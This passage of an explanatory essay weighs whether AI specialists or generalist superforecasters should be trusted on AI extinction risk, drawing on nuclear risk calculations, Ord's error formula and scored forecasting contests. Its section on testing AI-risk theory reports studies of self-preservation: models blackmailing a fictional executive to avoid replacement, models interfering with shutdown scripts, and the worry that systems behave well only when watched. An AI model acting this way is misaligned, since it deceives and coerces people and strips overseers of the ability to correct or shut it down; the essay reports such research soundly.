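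Extinction itself meets neither condition, because nobody has learned which signs precede it and nobody could receive feedback in time to use it. The outcome also depends on what governments and companies do over many decades. Kahneman and Klein think it is impossible to forecast political events that far ahead, partly because political experts did so badly in a long-running study of their forecasts. Their example is the sex of three dictators, which was settled by chance at conception. If Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been born girls, history would have taken another course, but nobody can say which one.

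This is a strong argument that novelty undercuts experts. On this view, AI specialists know a great deal, but they learned it by doing tasks other than judging extinction risk. An intuitive sense that AI will probably kill everyone, or probably won't, could therefore be correct only by luck.

The same reasoning applies to generalists. Superforecasters have had plenty of practice and feedback, but mostly on short-range questions, and their skill may not extend to long-range ones, just as an auditor can be skilled at some tasks and not others. Statistical rules can't replace human judgment here. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which simple statistical rules did better than professionals in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in only 8. But building such a rule requires a body of similar cases and an outcome to measure,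 and extinction from AI has neither.

### Reasoning from causes

AI specialists can reply that this research concerns intuitive judgments, whereas theirs rest on explicit reasoning. Someone who understands the causes of an event may be able to forecast it without having seen one like it. In early work, Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how different the two kinds of judgment can be. They asked statisticians, including two textbook authors, how many subjects various experiments would need. The statisticians' intuitive answers were poor, although they knew the rules for calculating good ones. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate the number instead of guessing.

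Nuclear physicists made some of the best-known attempts to calculate the effects of something new. During the Second World War, Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how he took his calculations to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the American bomb project. Bethe calculated that ignition was almost certainly impossible. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that Enrico Fermi still offered his fellow scientists a mischievous bet before the first test in 1945, on whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

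Three of the project's scientists made this argument in a 1946 report. For the fire to spread, nitrogen nuclei in the hot air would have to fuse and release energy faster than the air lost it. Hot air loses energy because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes since air is transparent. The scientists estimated both rates, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses always outweighed the gains.

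The scientists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another. Where they were unsure, they assumed whatever made a catastrophe more likely. They gave each reaction the highest plausible energy release, and in one version of the calculation they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they collided. They also considered the hydrogen in steam that an explosion might raise from the ocean. The margin of safety narrowed at extreme temperatures, but reaching those temperatures would take far larger bombs than anyone was considering at the time, and even then a further loss of energy would stop the reaction. They still asked for more research, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

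They were right, though the world's survival is weaker evidence of this than it seems because of the selection effect. Later research provided better evidence by showing that fusion is hard to start even on purpose. In 1979, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

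The same field made a serious error in 1954, when American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons and it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes the error to a model that was too narrow. The designers understood the relevant physics, but they left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

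Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a different kind of mistake. In a speech in September 1933, he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists then transformed atoms by firing charged particles at them. Most of the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released, and Rutherford was right that this method could never run a power station. But the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, uncharged particles that James Chadwick had discovered the year before. Chemists in Berlin found a suitable reaction, the splitting of uranium, in late 1938, and Fermi's team had a reactor running in Chicago by December 1942.

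Writers on risk retell these cases because the stakes were high or the mistakes embarrassing, while many routine calculations that came out right or slightly wrong are forgotten. Counting famous successes and failures therefore can't show how often specialists are right. The cases are still useful for comparing what the specialists had to know.

The scientists who studied the atmosphere only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains. They could be badly wrong about how nitrogen reacts and still reach the right conclusion, as long as their errors overstated the danger. Castle Bravo's designers had to predict the yield itself, so missing one reaction was enough to ruin their prediction. The actual yield was almost twice their upper estimate and almost four times their lower one, even though American scientists had already set off a hydrogen device. The two groups in the XPT disagree about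 an event that nobody has observed, and neither has a calculation that would rule out the other's answer.

Rutherford's case shows that a specialist can know how existing methods work without knowing which methods someone will invent. It also shows why deferring to specialists is difficult, since Szilard was a specialist too, but an outsider in 1933 who deferred to the most eminent person in the field would have believed Rutherford.

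A good theory also reduces the need for deference. Nobody has to rely on Bethe's instincts to accept that the atmosphere won't ignite, because other physicists can check the calculation. If AI specialists have a good causal argument, generalists can learn it and adjust their own forecasts. The specialists then keep an advantage only on the steps that take specialist knowledge to check.

### Testing the theory of AI risk

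The physicists of 1946 lacked some measurements, but they had decades of experiments and a theory that had passed many tests. The theory of AI risk has been tested less. One of its main claims is that a capable system with almost any goal will have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Another is that training may produce goals the designers never intended, and that a system with such goals might behave well only while people are watching. Writers on AI risk made these predictions well before there were systems to test them on.

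Some of this behavior has since appeared. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers access to email in a simulated company. In one scenario, the model could read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported the same year that some models had interfered with a script about to shut them down, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown.

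These results support the theory, since people who thought of AI as an ordinary tool would not have expected them. How strongly they support it depends on whether another explanation predicts the same behavior. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that had learned to continue such stories might resist shutdown in a test without having any lasting goal to protect. In 2025, a group that included scientists from the UK's AI Security Institute raised a further objection, comparing research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls.

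AI-risk theory is also less precise than nuclear physics. It explains why systems might resist being shut down but doesn't predict how often they would, so rates of 5% and 90% would both fit it. Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate of a catastrophe's probability against the frequency of smaller, more common accidents if the same theory predicts how often those should happen, but AI-risk theory doesn't yet make such predictions.

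Specialists therefore have some tested knowledge of how AI systems can go wrong, more than the research on intuition would suggest, so the third step is partly true. But an experiment in which a model blackmails a fictional executive does not measure the chance that a later system would try to kill everyone, let alone succeed. Both chances depend on many things besides how models work.

### Allowing for an unsound argument

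A forecaster who relies on a theory should allow for the possibility that it is wrong. When a scientist calculates the chance of a disaster, Ord and colleagues point out, the result is really the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first product is the argument's estimate multiplied by the probability that the argument is sound. The second is the risk contributed by the possibility that it is unsound. P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, can be called the fallback figure.

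The correction is largest for tiny probabilities. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The formula gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and journals retract papers only for errors that someone notices.

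Some people feared that particle colliders might create black holes or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists have given extremely small probabilities for such disasters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake. An influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the yearly risk below two in a billion, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

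The analysis was flawed because it had not allowed for the selection effect in the Earth's survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a greater danger.

For AI, consider someone whose argument gives a 0.1% chance of extinction if it is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is unsound, in which case the risk is 5%. The total is

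0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%,

which is almost six times the original estimate. Now consider an argument for a 20% chance of extinction. If it is as likely to be unsound as sound, and the risk would be 0.5% if it were unsound, the total is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 10% + 0.25% = 10.25%.

Doubt about the argument raises the low estimate and roughly halves the high one. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt can move an estimate in either direction. It raises the estimate only when the fallback figure is higher than the argument's estimate, though they are often read as saying that uncertainty makes risks greater.

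The two examples use fallback figures of 5% and 0.5%, neither of which comes from measurement. The table keeps the same chances of unsoundness and changes only the fallback figure. Its first and last rows use 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, the ends of the range Freitas-Groff found in his reference classes.

| Risk of extinction if the argument is unsound | Total for the 0.1% argument | Total for the 20% argument |
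|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 10.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.14% | 10.25% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 12.5% |
| 16.7% | 1.76% | 18.3% |

The low estimate's total varies by a factor of about 19, while the high estimate's total less than doubles. In the original low example, the fallback figure contributes 0.5 of the 0.59 percentage points, so someone defending a low estimate has to defend a view about what happens if their reasoning fails. For the high estimate, the chance that the argument is sound matters more. Lowering that chance from 50% to 10%, with the fallback figure still at 0.5%, would reduce the total from 10.25% to 2.45%.

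Ord and colleagues call the fallback figure the hardest part of the formula to estimate. For AI, the two sides have good reason to disagree about it, because each estimates it using the view that the formula was supposed to help assess. Someone worried about AI may think that if the reassuring arguments fail, humanity will face a hostile system more capable than itself. A skeptic may think that if the alarming arguments fail, AI will be like past technologies, which haven't killed everyone.

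Having several independent arguments can reduce reliance on the fallback figure. In a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. If they did not decay, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes without causing harm. If they did not keep a charge either, the long lives of dense stars, which cosmic rays also strike, showed that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

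People who think extinction from AI is unlikely also have several reasons, including that people would respond to warning signs and that killing everyone is very difficult. If either of two such arguments were enough to keep the risk low, both would have to fail for the risk to be high. If each had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of both failing would be only 1%. But a system far more capable than any human might both hide the warning signs and find a way to kill everyone. The arguments could then fail together, and the chance of that could be close to 10%.

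The formula also works better for a published calculation than for a person's overall judgment. A calculation can't fully account for its own possible errors, but a forecaster can consider how often similar arguments fail and include that doubt in the probability they give. Both XPT medians may already include this doubt, in which case applying the formula to them would count it twice.

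## Forecasting contests outside AI: specialists against generalists

If generalists' accuracy depends on base rates (step 1 of the argument from novelty), their lead over specialists should shrink on subjects with little history. Scored forecasts about politics, disease and nuclear weapons allow a rough test of this. The test is rough because few studies gave both groups the same questions, and the most famous comparison between them did not measure what people think it did.

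### Expert Political Judgment

Much of the doubt about specialists goes back to Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between 1987 and 2003 he asked experts for probabilities on changes of leader, government policy and the economy, mostly one, three or five years ahead. According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), the experts struggled to beat both people from other fields and a rule that simply projected base rates forward. The paper rejects the common summary that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

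*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviews the studies the two could find on these groups. Leech had remembered Tetlock's book as showing that top generalists match experts, but when he checked, he found that the "dilettantes" in its main experiment were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The book therefore suggests that a specialty adds little for someone who already has an advanced education, but it doesn't show that an untrained person can match a specialist.

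Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many small ideas, whom he called foxes, forecast better than those who explained everything with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs. But Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that Tetlock still values hedgehogs, because they do the deep thinking that produces detailed causal models, which foxes can weigh against one another. If that is right, a generalist's forecast may depend a good deal on specialists' work.

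Simple extrapolation did better than every group of experts in the book, which Kokotajlo takes as strong evidence for the outside view. That fits step 1, but a specialist can look up a base rate as easily as a generalist can. Base rates alone also can't explain why some generalists forecast much better than others with the same records.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community, ran the tournament that made superforecasters famous. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, such as whether violence in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%.

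The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers online, more than half of them with postgraduate training, and combined their forecasts. Each year it called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into their own teams. Kokotajlo reports that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

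These percentages refer to Brier scores, so they don't mean 60% or 78% more correct answers. The tournament used the original version of the score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and so runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on ten yes-or-no questions and eight of the events happen. Each of the eight costs 0.08, which is 0.04 for "yes" and another 0.04 for "no". Each of the other two costs 1.28. The average is

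(8 × 0.08 + 2 × 1.28) / 10 = 0.32,

which was a middling score in the tournament. To lower it by 30%, a well-calibrated forecaster would have to say 87% and be right 87% of the time. The best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.14, about what someone would get by saying 92% or 93% and being right that often.

Luck can't explain much of the superforecasters' success, since about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. The most accurate forecasters were more intelligent and open-minded, knew more about politics, spent longer on each question, and updated their forecasts more often.

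Some of these traits might only correlate with accuracy, but the project also ran experiments. Mellers et al. randomly assigned forecasters to test the effects of training, teamwork and grouping the best performers together. The training took about an hour and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested it across all four years of the tournament, and Tetlock and his coauthors put the gain from training at 8 to 12%. Kokotajlo reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

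Base rates seem to have been an especially useful part of the training. The project asked trained forecasters which of its principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Only one, looking for comparable cases, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Forecasters reported their own methods, so this is weaker evidence than an experimental result, but it agrees with what a superforecaster told Kokotajlo.

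The other sources of accuracy depend less directly on a long record of similar events. Even on a new subject, a forecaster can follow the news closely, change a probability when the facts change and listen to a teammate's objection. Step 1 is therefore too strong if it means that generalists have nothing to offer without base rates. The tournament can't show how much of their accuracy they would keep, because almost any question about a war, an election or a treaty has some precedents.

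Its results are also weaker evidence that forecasters can do without subject knowledge than the word "generalist" might suggest. Volunteers who knew more about politics tended to be more accurate, and superforecasters knew more than the other volunteers, whose political knowledge was already above average. A forecaster who knows a lot about world politics may be a generalist by profession and still have much of the knowledge that matters for these questions, but might know far less about AI.

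### The 30% claim

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat American intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, wrote in November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about that much better than the average analyst. People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed IARPA's tournament, and his colleagues.

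Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market for intelligence analysts. In such a market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the group's probability. On 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method scored 34.7% better than the analysts' market.

Leech and Yagudin argue that part of this gap came from the method rather than the people. The project collected probabilities directly and gave more weight to forecasters with good records. It then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%, which helps when forecasters are too cautious because each has only part of the evidence. The market used none of these adjustments. Goldstein's team had also tried about twenty methods and picked the best one after seeing the results, though several others did almost as well.

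The project had its own prediction market, which makes a fairer comparison with the analysts' market. In the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin found that the project's market did 10% better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

Their review then needed a correction too, because it had described the winning method as the work of superforecasters. A reader pointed out that the method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers with those of a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin changed the wording, and a representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

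In a longer reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for the company, said it had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They admitted that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion, but stood by the 34.7% figure as a comparison of the project's methods with the analysts' market. They added that superforecasters had their own market the following year, and that it was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts. This is indirect evidence for superforecasters, because the analysts were not part of the second comparison. It is also unclear where Ignatius got his figure, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

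Even a clear victory over the analysts would not have shown that generalists beat specialists, because participants chose their own questions and nobody outside the agencies knows how often they kept to their own subjects. As a commenter on the review observed, an analyst who studies the Horn of Africa could have been trading on the price of the ruble.

Comparing the market with ordinary intelligence reports is no easier, because reports usually express uncertainty in words. In one study, five analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities that the writers seemed to have in mind. The market was more accurate than these estimates. Mandel (2019) disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. Leech and Yagudin note one of his reasons, that the analysts who were better forecasters themselves also extracted more accurate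 forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, though among only five analysts. The study may therefore have measured the analysts' own judgment as much as that of the specialists who wrote the reports.

It is therefore uncertain whether generalists have the lead that step 1 tries to explain, even on familiar subjects. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that forecasters with good records beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but found surprisingly few studies that compared these forecasters with experts.

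### Disease and other surprises

COVID-19 was less familiar to forecasters than an election. Epidemiologists knew a great deal about earlier outbreaks, but nobody had experience with this virus or the policies governments adopted against it.

In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues at the University of Cambridge asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four numbers about the pandemic, such as how many people in the country would die of it by the end of the year. For each number, participants gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. If they were well calibrated, their ranges would contain the true value for three of the four numbers on average. The experts' ranges did so for only 1.8, which means they were too confident, and they substantially underestimated the pandemic. The public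 did worse than the experts, and so did the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

The Cambridge survey had no group of trained forecasters. The Institute for Progress article reports that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, beat a panel of experts at predicting American cases and deaths. Many of those users would have practiced on other questions, and they could see one another's forecasts, so the result may reflect their method more than their lack of specialization.

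A project by Johns Hopkins University and the forecasting company Hypermind came closer to a fair contest. Its 562 volunteers, who included public health professionals and experienced forecasters, answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, with 217 possible answers in total. The forecasters outperformed the experts by about 3%, and people who were both did best. Leech and Yagudin call this the only study to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, but the analysis was unpublished when they described it. The experts had all volunteered for a forecasting contest, so they may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. If so, the forecasters' advantage over experts in general would be larger.

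The advantages of 3% on disease and 10% on geopolitics don't establish a trend, although they differ in the direction step 1 would predict. The 10% could easily have been chance, the contests used different people and methods, and many of the diseases had plenty of past data.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a clearer case of generalists being slow to accept something unusual. American intelligence agencies warned of a notable risk in early December 2021 and later called it very high. Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February, and on February 18, six days before the invasion, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. But the agencies also had secret evidence about Russia's plans, so their success is weak evidence of how well specialists judge novelty from the same facts as everyone else. With COVID-19, by contrast, a Metaculus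 user gave one of the earliest warnings, when many public health experts were playing it down.

Leech and Yagudin suspect that expertise matters more on technical subjects, and they gave a 40% probability that machine learning is one of them. If it is, recruiting specialists who like forecasting might be better than relying on generalists. Someone who can't understand a question about advanced mathematics won't answer it well, however good their forecasting habits. This reason to doubt generalists doesn't depend on base rates, and it applies to old technical subjects as much as new ones.

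### Forecasts over 25 years

Extinction by 2100 is a long-range question as well as an unusual one, and few long-range forecasts have been scored. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, found that past forecasts were often too vague to check and seldom included probabilities.

Some of Tetlock's forecasts avoided both problems. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. Everyone gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last forecast period ended in 2022.

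Fifteen of the participants counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation because they had worked on the subject, and nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists in borders and secession. The others were highly educated generalists with no record of superior forecasting. Tetlock and his coauthors deliberately chose slow-changing subjects and left out easy cases, such as whether Iceland would acquire nuclear weapons. Even so, only 12% of the listed proliferation changes and 23% of the border changes occurred within 25 years.

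The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rules at the bottom are benchmarks, one that predicts the base rate for every question and one that always predicts no change.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other participants | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Base rate for every question | 0.10 | 0.17 |
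| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The proliferation specialists clearly did better than the other participants. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not, while the others gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for the others.

Specialists in borders had no such advantage. They assigned an average probability of 37% to the border changes that occurred, slightly less than the 41% everyone else assigned. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy on borders also declined about two and a half times as fast.

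Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the two subjects differ because specialists understand the technical requirements for building a bomb well, while political scientists have fewer dependable principles about what makes a border move. Much of the useful knowledge about proliferation was also simple. A forecaster could do fairly well by asking whether a country had an active weapons program, whether its leaders felt its existence was in danger, and whether alliances or sanctions might change their minds. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

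This study is the best evidence from outside AI that specialist knowledge can improve forecasts over decades. It gives only limited support to the third step of the argument from novelty, because proliferation had precedents. Five countries had declared nuclear arsenals by 1988, others had started and abandoned programs, and specialists had studied both. Extinction from AI depends partly on what is technically possible, as proliferation does, and also on how governments and other groups respond, as border changes do. The study gives a reason to listen to specialists on the technical part.

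The study is also small. All the positive cases on proliferation came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The significance tests treated each country at each horizon as a separate observation, although a person who was right about Pakistan at 10 years would usually be right about it at 25. The researchers checked whether near misses would have changed the result. If Iran had acquired a bomb, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, while a wider arms race in the Middle East would have reduced it without removing it. Participants spent about a minute on each country, which probably made both groups less accurate.

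The forecasts also show how people handle risk that accumulates. If an event has a probability f of happening in each period, independently of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 10% risk every five years therefore comes to 41% over 25 years. Most participants who gave a risk of at least 10% for the first five years raised it too little for the longer periods, apparently because they stayed too close to their first answer. The proliferation specialists' answers came closest to the formula. Someone estimating the risk from AI by 2100 could make the same mistake by starting from an estimate for the next few years. However, the formula assumes a constant risk, which few people on either side expect for AI.

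### When the event has almost never happened

The 1997 participants also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. No country had done so since 1945, so of the questions in these contests, this one comes closest to asking about a catastrophe without recent precedent. Proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other participants gave it 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better.

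The specialists were less worried than the generalists, the opposite of the pattern on AI. Tetlock and his coauthors had expected professional interest to make proliferation experts exaggerate the danger, but these experts overestimated proliferation by less than the other participants did. Specialists therefore don't always overstate the dangers they study, though people who choose to study AI risk may differ in this respect from people who chose to study nuclear strategy during or just after the Cold War.

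The specialists' better score may also have been luck. If the true risk of a nuclear attack had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without one would still have been 28%. An attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. The two groups' longer-range forecasts were nearly the same, at about 30% for 50 years ahead and 40% for 100 years, so even a reliable ranking would not have helped anyone choose between them.

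Tetlock and his coauthors recommend using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score for forecasts of catastrophes. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, which penalizes the second person noticeably more for giving a probability ten times lower. A superforecaster's reputation rests mainly on Brier scores, which barely penalize this kind of error.

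The contests also used questions and scales badly suited to small probabilities. The Good Judgment Project's questions were meant to have answers between 10% and 90%. In the 25-year study, participants had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round to zero if that was closer. On that scale, both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI and the experts' 3% would have rounded to zero.

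A contest could in principle test forecasts that small. Suppose it asked about 100 unrelated events, and generalists gave each a 0.38% chance while specialists gave each 3%. The chance that none of the events happened would be 5% if the specialists were right and 68% if the generalists were. If none happened, the result would favor the generalists by a factor of about 14, far more than human survival to 2100 would. But the questions would have to concern dangers that people can survive and count. A win for the generalists would show that they are right to be calm about most dangers, but someone who accepts the argument from novelty could still reply that AI is not like most dangers.

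## Resolved forecasts of AI progress: how each group handled surprise

Forecasts of AI progress come closer to testing the argument from novelty than forecasts about nuclear weapons or borders. XPT participants finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of their forecasts were about how well AI systems would soon do on difficult tests, and the systems improved faster than either group expected.

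### The 38 resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. That September, the organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of them, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four achievements in AI. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are sets of problems researchers use to compare AI models: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

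| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on all four questions, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But an uninformed forecast of 50% for each outcome would have beaten both groups on every question.

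The experts' lead disappears across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and other signs of AI progress. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical accuracy, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as "overall performance parity". The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. By comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

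Although the two groups did equally well across many subjects, the lead one of them had on AI still matters because AI is the subject in dispute. But that lead comes from only a few closely related questions.

### How much the Olympiad result counts

A likelihood ratio compares how probable two rival views made the thing that happened. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the two groups' forecasts of the Olympiad equally likely to be the right ones to trust. After the gold medal, the odds in the experts' favor become

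1 × 8.6% / 2.3% ≈ 3.7,

which is a probability of about 79%. This is a useful amount of evidence, but it only ranks the two groups against each other. The same calculation would favor a person who had said 50% over the experts by a factor of 5.8.

The four outcomes in the table are not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Their ratios therefore can't simply be multiplied, which would give about 65. If a superforecaster had learned in 2022 how high the MATH score would go, they would surely have raised their probability of an Olympiad gold, and the gold medal would then have counted less against them.

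The size of this effect depends on how strongly the groups thought the outcomes were connected. If they considered them independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a 0.003% chance of all four happening and the experts' imply 0.2%, a ratio of 65. If they instead thought that any AI able to win Olympiad gold would also achieve the other three scores, the chance of all four is just the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the ratio stays at 3.7. If both groups saw the connection in the same way, the ratio for all four questions together is between 3.7 and 65, and probably much nearer 3.7.

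None of these ratios applies directly to the odds of extinction. They measure who better predicted what AI systems could do, and a person can expect rapid progress and still expect people to keep it under control.

### Foresight, or a habit of expecting change

The experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because they were inclined to expect a lot of change in their chosen field and AI happened to change a lot.

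Questions about climate technology help distinguish between these explanations. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. So the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

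That pattern fits the habit explanation, although two questions about climate technology are little evidence. Specialists in general don't seem to share the habit. The proliferation specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study were better than the other participants at telling which countries would go nuclear, which takes more than a tendency to expect change. People who work on a technology may be more prone to the habit than people who study a danger, since many of them chose the work because they believed in the technology's promise.

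In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023), a professor at Berkeley, reviews the forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores that he paid for on Hypermind in 2021. The forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% by the middle of 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. He recalls that the experts he talked to, himself included, had also underestimated progress, and his impression at the time was that they were further off than the forecasters. These hallway conversations are weak evidence, but they suggest that specialists had no obvious advantage when the first big surprise came.

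An AI system called Minerva unexpectedly raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50% just as XPT participants were submitting their first forecasts. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%, barely higher than Minerva's score. The AI experts' initial forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but these still seemed too low to him.

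People who work in a field have the advantage of hearing about new results early. One XPT participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had declined to forecast MMLU because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. But this knowledge is most useful for forecasts a year or two ahead, and generalists can get much of it by reading the news, so it is a poor reason to defer to experts on forecasts for 2100.

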